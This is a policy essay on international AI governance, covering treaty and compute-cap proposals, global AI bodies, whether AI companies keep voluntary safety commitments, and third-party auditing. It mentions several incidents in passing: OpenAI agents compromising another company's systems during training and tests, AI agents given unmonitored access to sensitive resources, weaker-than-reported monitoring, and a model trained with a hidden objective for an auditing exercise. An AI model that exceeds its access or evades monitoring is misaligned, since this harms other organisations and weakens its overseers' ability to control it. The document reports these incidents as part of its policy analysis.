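Andrea Miotti proposes a Multilateral AGI Consortium, an international laboratory that would run the world's only facility for advanced AI and share its discoveries once it had shown they were safe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also drafts a treaty that would ban everyone from training AI above an agreed amount of computation. The consortium's monopoly would end the race between companies, but outsiders would have no comparable laboratory to check its work against.

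### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California go furthest. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Their draft agreement would stop progress towards it until researchers had solved that problem, possibly for decades, but would let people keep using existing models.

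| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

A university that wanted to use 10^23 operations to train a model of protein structures would have to apply for approval, use techniques on an official list and accept monitoring. The agreement would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. The limit for new models is low by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

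Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their theoretical speed, would need about four years to reach the 10^24 limit.

The most controversial provision restricts research into better AI methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations four years from now would match one trained with about 8 × 10^25 today. Without research limits, countries would have to keep lowering the threshold, and ordinary computers might eventually be able to train the models it is meant to cover.

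The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the agreement's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the thresholds immediately, but the changes would expire after 30 days unless the council approved them. Countries that did not join the agreement would lose access to AI chips.

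Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the US lead and impose large costs on industry. They also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency measures. The case for these sacrifices depends heavily on their estimate of the danger. A government that considered extinction very unlikely would probably prefer certification or inspection. Waiting would make control harder, however, because once a model can automate much of AI research, limiting training is no longer enough and governments would also have to control how people run it.

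### Altman's proposals and the UN-based designs

Altman said again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world might need a body like the IAEA for AI, able to respond quickly as circumstances changed. He also warned that "centralisation of this technology in one company or country could lead to ruin", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

OpenAI's later proposals gave the United States a larger role. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a US-led body with China as a member. One way to build it would be to link CAISI with other countries' AI testing institutes. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that White House officials had indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

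In June Altman took the idea to the G7 summit in Évian, France, where Lehane described it as a forum for "the different democratic countries". Countries that agreed on standards would have a better chance of keeping their access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). In Altman's July version, companies as well as countries could earn access by following the rules. SiliconANGLE reports that the forum would also provide impartial analysis of AI's risks and act as a check on developers.

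Designs based on the United Nations start with a wider membership, and Maas and Villalobos describe two of them. Whitfield proposes a UN framework convention on AI, like the one on climate change, followed by a protocol with enforceable rules. Nindler proposes an enforcement agency that the Security Council could back with force in extreme cases.

| Design | Members | Who decides | Leverage over states |
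|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Altman, July | Countries and companies that follow the rules | US-led; no voting rule given | Access to frontier models |
| Whitfield's UN convention | UN member states | The parties negotiate the rules; a parliamentary assembly helps supervise | An inspection authority and enforceable rules |
| Nindler's agency | Countries that join its treaty | The Security Council, for any use of force | Force, as a last resort |
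| Trager and colleagues | Any country that meets the standards | A board with frontier states, other states, experts and civil society | Trade in AI products and chips |

Voting rules are difficult to design because an international AI body needs the few countries with the most advanced AI to join. If every country had an equal vote, those few could easily be outvoted, so they might stay out. Under Security Council rules, the United States and China could each veto action against its own companies. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's compromise. Its board reserves seats for the ten countries with the most advanced nuclear technology at the time, and other countries fill the rest.

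A company can apply Altman's leverage in minutes by opening or closing access, but the leverage works only while American models are clearly better than the alternatives. Tanner and colleagues report that some firms already use Chinese models where American ones are less affordable or accessible. A country that can download a good Chinese model has less to lose by staying out of the forum.

### Recognising one another's approvals

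The mutual recognition that Google and Thomas hope for would be a lighter form of cooperation. A model that passed its tests in the United States could go on sale in Japan without repeating them, and vice versa. Developers would save time, and each government would keep its companies' secrets within the country. The countries would have to trust one another's regulators, but they could do this without a world agency.

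Aviation shows both the appeal and the limits of international cooperation. China recognises foreign aircraft certificates if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. European regulators have long relied on much of the FAA's work, but after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes they conducted their own review and cleared the aircraft about two months after the FAA did.

Recognition for AI would need a similar common minimum. Without one, a developer could seek approval in the most lenient country and sell everywhere. Recognition would also do little for a country with no frontier developers, which would accept other countries' approvals but have none of its own to offer. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* raises a related doubt about Hassabis's US standards body, since it is unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval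 except to reach US customers.

### What exists so far

Several international bodies already do some of this work, but none of them can inspect a developer without its consent or delay a release.

| Body | Members | Mandate | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Three years of scientific assessments | A preliminary report in July 2026 |
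| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states, with companies and civil society taking part | Discussion; one more session, in May 2027 | A two-day session in Geneva in July 2026 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes (its name at launch in 2024) | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China | Cooperation on testing and research | A mission statement and joint tests of models |
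| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries had signed by July 2026 | Cooperation on innovation | A founding agreement |
| G7 talks | Seven governments, with invited countries and companies | Informal talks between leaders | A declaration on protecting children online, but no AI forum |

The UN panel, led by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. Its leaders made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. That protects the panel's credibility but leaves the Global Dialogue to decide what to do.

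The Dialogue has made little progress. Before it met, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The US sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. At a later meeting described by Tanner and colleagues, some experts saw an opportunity for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. It seems odd that the panel will keep producing evidence after the Dialogue's last scheduled session.

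Government AI institutes have more technical skill. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes them as perhaps the first kind of AI governance body that several governments set up in a similar form. At their network's launch in San Francisco, they presented a joint test of one of Meta's Llama models, which they had run partly to find out why different testers can get different results. This is useful groundwork for recognizing each other's test results. But most of the institutes rely on companies' cooperation, and none can make another country accept its findings.

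China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. China presents it as open to every country and as a way to help others build their own AI. No Western country and few African ones have signed so far. Some experts at the meeting thought it was mostly for show and that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models. The organisation might still attract governments that want AI infrastructure more than safety rules, and the Dialogue's consultation suggests there are many.

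### Who would have a say

A US-led forum would leave most countries subject to standards they did not help write, and its members dependent on Washington. Altman made his case to the G7 five days after the Trump administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. He told the leaders that OpenAI respected their sovereignty but that US law would govern the company (*OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*, The Star, 2026). If the US government can withdraw access to models overnight, the forum cannot guarantee that access, which is the main reward for joining.

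Supporters of a club reply that a small group can start sooner and admit others later. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and many countries outside the G7 now follow the task force's standards, partly to avoid being blacklisted. Wheeler, who uses this example in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), would accept the companies' offer to help write standards if governments and civil society also took part and the standards were binding. But Ho and colleagues warn that starting with a club can make other countries harder to recruit. The task force also had no serious rival, whereas countries that dislike an American AI club can turn to China's organisation.

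A universal body would be fairer but might agree only on what its most reluctant members accept. Erdélyi and Goldsmith concluded in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an international organisation with binding powers should regulate AI, but they proposed starting with a looser forum because states were not yet willing to give up that much control.

International institutions could have different members for different jobs. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares several groups that could set standards. It rates a group of like-minded countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and suggests using it alongside a US-China group and a global one. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also expects several overlapping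 institutions. Some researchers cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would strengthen existing bodies because they doubt that governments can create new ones soon. This seems the most realistic course, though overlapping bodies could let a government or company pick the most lenient one.

Other critics worry that a world regulator would be too powerful. Howard, cited by Maas and Villalobos, argues that central control over advanced AI would favour the companies that already lead, along with criminals willing to steal their models. An agency that tracked chips and monitored researchers could also help an authoritarian government watch its own citizens.

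Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is more dangerous, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. They would limit the regulator's powers by law and make its work transparent. Their answer is reasonable for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't give other countries a say. Brazil, for example, could send a delegate to the Executive Council's discussions if the council invited it, but only the United States and China would initially have a vote.

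Trager and colleagues' design carries less of this risk because national governments would keep the power to license and punish companies. The international organisation could withdraw a country's certificate but could not shut down a laboratory there.

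## Do companies keep voluntary safety promises?

A treaty or new agency could take years to set up. In the meantime, most safety rules for frontier models are promises the companies wrote themselves. A simple game shows why even a well-meaning company might not keep them.

### The race in numbers

Suppose two firms, A and B, are about to release competing models. Each can spend a few months on safety tests or skip them. The numbers below are invented and show how much each outcome is worth to A and B, in that order.

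| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A skips | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B tests, A gets 8 by testing and 10 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by skipping. A gets 2 more by skipping either way, and B faces the same choice. So both skip and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both tested. A promise to test doesn't change these numbers by itself.

A penalty makes testing the better choice, whatever the rival does, if skipping tests then costs a firm more than 2 on average. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine has to be above 8, because a quarter of 8 is 2. With a 5% chance, it has to be above 40, four times the most either firm could gain from the release. With better inspection, smaller fines are therefore enough.

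Reputation could have the same effect if customers, employees or investors found out that a firm had skipped its tests and punished it with a loss of more than 2.

Repeated competition could also lead firms to keep their promises. Suppose the firms compete again with each generation of models, and each tests until the other skips testing, then skips for good. A firm that skips first gains 2 in that round but loses 3 in every later round, because it gets 5 instead of 8. It has no net gain from cheating if it values each round at least 40% as much as the one before. If its rival takes an extra round to notice, the firm gains 2 twice, and the threshold rises to about 63%. The incentive to keep testing disappears if a firm expects one release to put it so far ahead that later rounds no longer matter, which some people expect from automated AI research.

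There are more real developers than in this game, and some may value safety for its own sake. The game is still useful for judging the evidence because it suggests checking who could see a broken promise and what a developer would lose by breaking it.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The most detailed study of AI companies' promises covers those made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find flaws. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers, and the whole team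 settled those.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. This gap may be weak evidence of the Forum's influence, since its members include the companies with the most to report about frontier models.

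Companies did best when a promise suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also a form of advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of the low scores probably reflect reasonable secrecy, because a detailed account of a company's security would help a thief. But for each security question, at least one company had published something, so the others could probably have said more.

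The wording of the commitments made some of them easy to satisfy. The average score for watermarking was 92%, partly because many signatories don't make audio or images and so had nothing to watermark. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for useful steps even when their other actions worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with a child-safety group, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

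### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed these commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.

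Most of the frameworks that did appear were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%.

Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done it. This makes broken promises hard to count. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards, for example, can almost never be clearly broken, unlike a promise to pause if a test gives a particular result.

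### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the best-known comparison of developers, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies for the index in July, using 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. They used public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey, then averaged their grades.

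Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. No company got more than a C- for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

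These grades measure more than whether companies keep their promises, so a company that promised very little and did all of it would still get a bad grade. The reviewers also decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and several of them, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are well-known critics of the industry. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the White House accord or the hacking incidents that came to light over the summer.

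Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also backed away from bans on military use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

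### What public documents cannot show

A score of zero in the study by Wang and colleagues can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work and didn't publish it. High scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI ranked first, but in 2026 its agents compromised another company's systems during internal training and tests. The scores also can't show whether a promise changed what a company did, because it might have tested its models anyway to protect its brand.

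Outsiders cannot check some promises by reading a company's published policies, because only insiders know whether they were kept. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence. The following year Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the research team had never received close to that amount.

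Sometimes even the company doesn't know whether it is keeping its safety promises. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for 11 months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the disclosure, notes that Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. Any outsider who graded Anthropic's published safeguards during those months would have credited it with a filter that was not fully working.

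### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework and, for a while, the strictest. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people with modest resources make biological weapons, the company would have matching safeguards in place. Without those safeguards, it had to hold the model back and, if necessary, pause training.

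The policy did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025 the company switched on the stricter safeguards for its new model even though it could not tell whether the model had crossed the biological threshold. It also says it built its filters for dangerous biological requests to meet the policy's requirements.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer commits the company to stop on its own. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

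- Its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Newer models passed most of the quick biological tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.
- Governments had not followed. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would act as a shared alarm, but the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
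- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cited RAND's study of model-weight security, which called the highest level of protection against state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic had never fully defined those higher requirements, so it could have technically kept its promise by making them easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. The new policy instead separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The company also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade its own progress toward them, and produce a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

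In the game, this amounts to refusing to be the lone tester with a payoff of 3. That is understandable, but the original promise was valuable mainly because it seemed to apply in that situation. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also admits that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself. So Anthropic did not break the policy's terms, but rivals and the public cannot rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite before it becomes burdensome.

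*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not follow. But it warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Some had already moved in this direction. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

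Companies can keep promises despite commercial pressure. The Pentagon issued its ultimatum over Anthropic's contract limits on the day the company published the new policy, and Anthropic lost its federal business rather than drop the limits. Those limits were specific, and the Pentagon and the public would have known at once if the company had abandoned them. The pause commitment, by contrast, depended on test results that Anthropic itself found ambiguous.

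### What METR found in the unpublished report

The second promised risk report, published in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low". This is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions while doing important work. The report also disclosed much that was embarrassing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz lists one episode in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions, and another in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

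METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, then read the internal version, including passages that Anthropic removed before publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on 20 October that the risk was probably low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

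Access to the internal version of the report made a clear difference on one subject, Anthropic's monitoring. Examples in that version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the published report would therefore have been too optimistic about this safeguard, which becomes more important as models improve.

The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on the internal report alone, so they could not check its claims against the company's records. Anthropic also had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. But these rights would have let the company keep a harsher review from the public.

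A later METR assessment went deeper, but its results for the public were more mixed. In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's internal report gave a central estimate just below double and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

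Describing that indicator as "less than two" was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the assessment, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and state which ones depended on redacted evidence. This is far better than no review, but outsiders must largely trust METR's judgement.

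### Chemicals and air pollution

The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary safety promises than AI companies, which have been making them for only a few years. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, the industry feared stricter laws and a lasting loss of public trust. In 1988 the main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Every member had to adopt the codes, but for years nobody outside a company had to check that it followed them, and the association did not expel firms that ignored them.

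King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release figures that US law requires plants to report. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

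Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that it reduced accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. One likely reason is that an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and stops its production, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If AI companies behave similarly, they will be more reliable at preventing outages and data theft than at preventing a pandemic.

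Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied promises that firms made under the threat of legal enforcement. The US Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to plants that searched for their own violations and reported them. The study followed industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

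Plants followed through less often when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions, whereas in the simple game a threat can only help. Perhaps some of them volunteered mainly to placate the regulator. The six companies that signed the White House accord did so soon after a run of hacking incidents, while senators were discussing a power to block their models. The plants' position was not quite the same, but their record is a reason to look at what the companies do rather than at how willingly they signed.

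### Nuclear operators

The best case for letting companies police one another is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experts from other utilities spends weeks at each plant, watches the staff at work and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the assembled chief executives, so one whose plant is badly run has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

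Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to about one a year by the early 1990s. INPO was only part of the reason, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also became stricter after Three Mile Island.

The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own safety body, worked with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that their executives were to blame, and the top executives soon left. INPO's advice had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

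Peer review can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor. Both INPO and the NRC had examined the plant while the damage was growing.

### Why some promises hold

| Programme | Who checks | What a firm risks by falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in its first decade | The firm itself | Very little | Members cut pollution more slowly than non-members |
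| Self-policing under the Clean Air Act | The plant, with government inspectors behind it | Legal penalties | Better follow-through where inspectors watched closely |
| INPO | Experts from other operators, alongside the NRC | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, possible closure by the NRC | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns |
| AI safety frameworks | The developer, sometimes with reviewers it invites | Bad publicity and, in some US states, fines | Uneven, with the pause pledges weakened |

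The promises that firms kept were those where someone outside the firm could see a failure and the firm would face serious consequences for it. Those consequences could come from outside the industry group. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations cannot close a reactor, but its members knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could.

Nuclear operators also had unusually strong reasons to care about one another's safety. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and every reactor owner would have to contribute to the compensation. Most utilities were regional monopolies at the time, so a company could show a neighbour how it ran its control room without losing customers. A disaster at one AI developer might similarly bring harsh laws for all. But AI developers compete for the same customers, which limits what they will let one another learn, as Anthropic's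 redactions show. An AI version of INPO would probably need reviewers who don't work for rivals.

Safety is also harder to measure in AI. Unplanned reactor shutdowns and tonnes of toxic waste are easy to count, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a model came to escaping its developer's control. The accord's requirement to hire auditors could help build one, but only if the auditors can see incident records and publish at least part of what they find.

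### The companies' reply

Companies argue that a voluntary promise can do good even if the company that made it later changes it, because others can copy it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that these policies helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. No law required developers to publish a safety framework in 2023, but several did by 2026, and legislators could draw on documents that companies had already tried.

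Amodei made a broader version of this argument in October 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that safety is practical and so raises the standard for everyone. As evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices for safety, he cited its strict biological safeguards and its support for SB 53 when regulation was very unpopular. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these choices were sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

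The order of events mostly supports Anthropic's claim about influence, but lawmakers copied the form of the frameworks more than any particular standard. SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and weaken it later if it publishes the new version and a justification. Calvin also objected that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he considers weaker than its voluntary policy and which has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends the separate document as necessary for flexibility. Having two documents also means that California can hold Anthropic to the compliance framework, while the company can still revise its more ambitious voluntary policy, as it did in February.

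## Who appoints and pays the inspector?

Under the White House accord, each company chooses and pays the auditor that will check its safety controls. Factories, banks and aircraft makers have used similar arrangements for decades, and some have failed badly. The best evidence on how to fix such arrangements comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

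In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in a proposal for AI. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

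*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers changed the system in 2009 and 2010 for about half of the 473 plants in their study, which they chose at random:

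1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

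The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of those plants so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems. The table shows how many readings of airborne particles fell just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of the limit. An auditor inventing a number would probably choose one in this range.

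| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random draw chose the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors chosen by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly at the plants assigned to them by lot, so the improvement came from the new incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

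About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the authors' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. But nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over.

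The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks do little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and plants can still bribe an auditor who is paid a fixed fee if nobody checks the readings. The researchers also warn that the effects might weaken after two years if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. The same changes might achieve less elsewhere, because Gujarat's old system was so poor. Still, the results convinced the state, and since 2015 its software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee.

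### Which parts would work for AI

Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy. A government body could collect fees from developers, pay each evaluator a flat rate and assign evaluators at random. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. If only three organisations were qualified to evaluate frontier models, a developer would soon be assigned the same one again, and the evaluator's staff might hope to work for that developer one day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. This seems sensible for AI too, since evaluators must learn how a developer's internal systems work.

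Back-checks would be harder to copy, partly because there are fewer results to check. If a second team repeated each test with a probability of 20%, an evaluator that faked one result would usually go undetected. If it faked five, the second team would repeat at least one of them about 67% of the time. A pollution auditor takes many readings in a year, but the decision to release a model may depend on two or three test results, so the second team would have to repeat most of them.

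The lack of a settled method of measurement is a bigger problem. Two technicians who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but two teams that try to get around a model's safeguards may honestly disagree because one thought of a better attack. A bonus for matching the second team's results could encourage evaluators to run only standard tests, which might miss new dangers.

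Alternatively, whoever hires the inspector could secretly plant a flaw and check whether the inspector reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work in favour of such contracts. For AI, a government laboratory could train a hidden fault into a copy of a model. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had less access to the model. Such a test measures an evaluator's skill and effort, but only for faults that someone has already thought of.

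Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, but the accord gives no one a comparable power over a developer that does badly in an audit. More honest audits might therefore change less in AI than they did in Gujarat.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription, but in 1970 the agencies began charging the issuers of the securities instead, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of a Senate investigation. A bank that had bundled thousands of mortgages into a security would pay Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate it, and could take its next deal to a competitor if it disliked the rating.

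The three largest rating agencies doubled their combined yearly revenue to more than $6 billion between 2002 and 2007, mostly by rating complex products, according to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee. The investigators found that analysts knew the mortgage market was getting riskier. But *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* explains that accurate ratings would have discouraged investors and reduced the agencies' profits. Internal documents described the agencies as "beholden" to the investment banks, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Analysts also faced threats of dismissal if they lost business, according to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P*. From July 2007, Moody's and S&P cut the vast majority of their top ratings on mortgage securities to junk.

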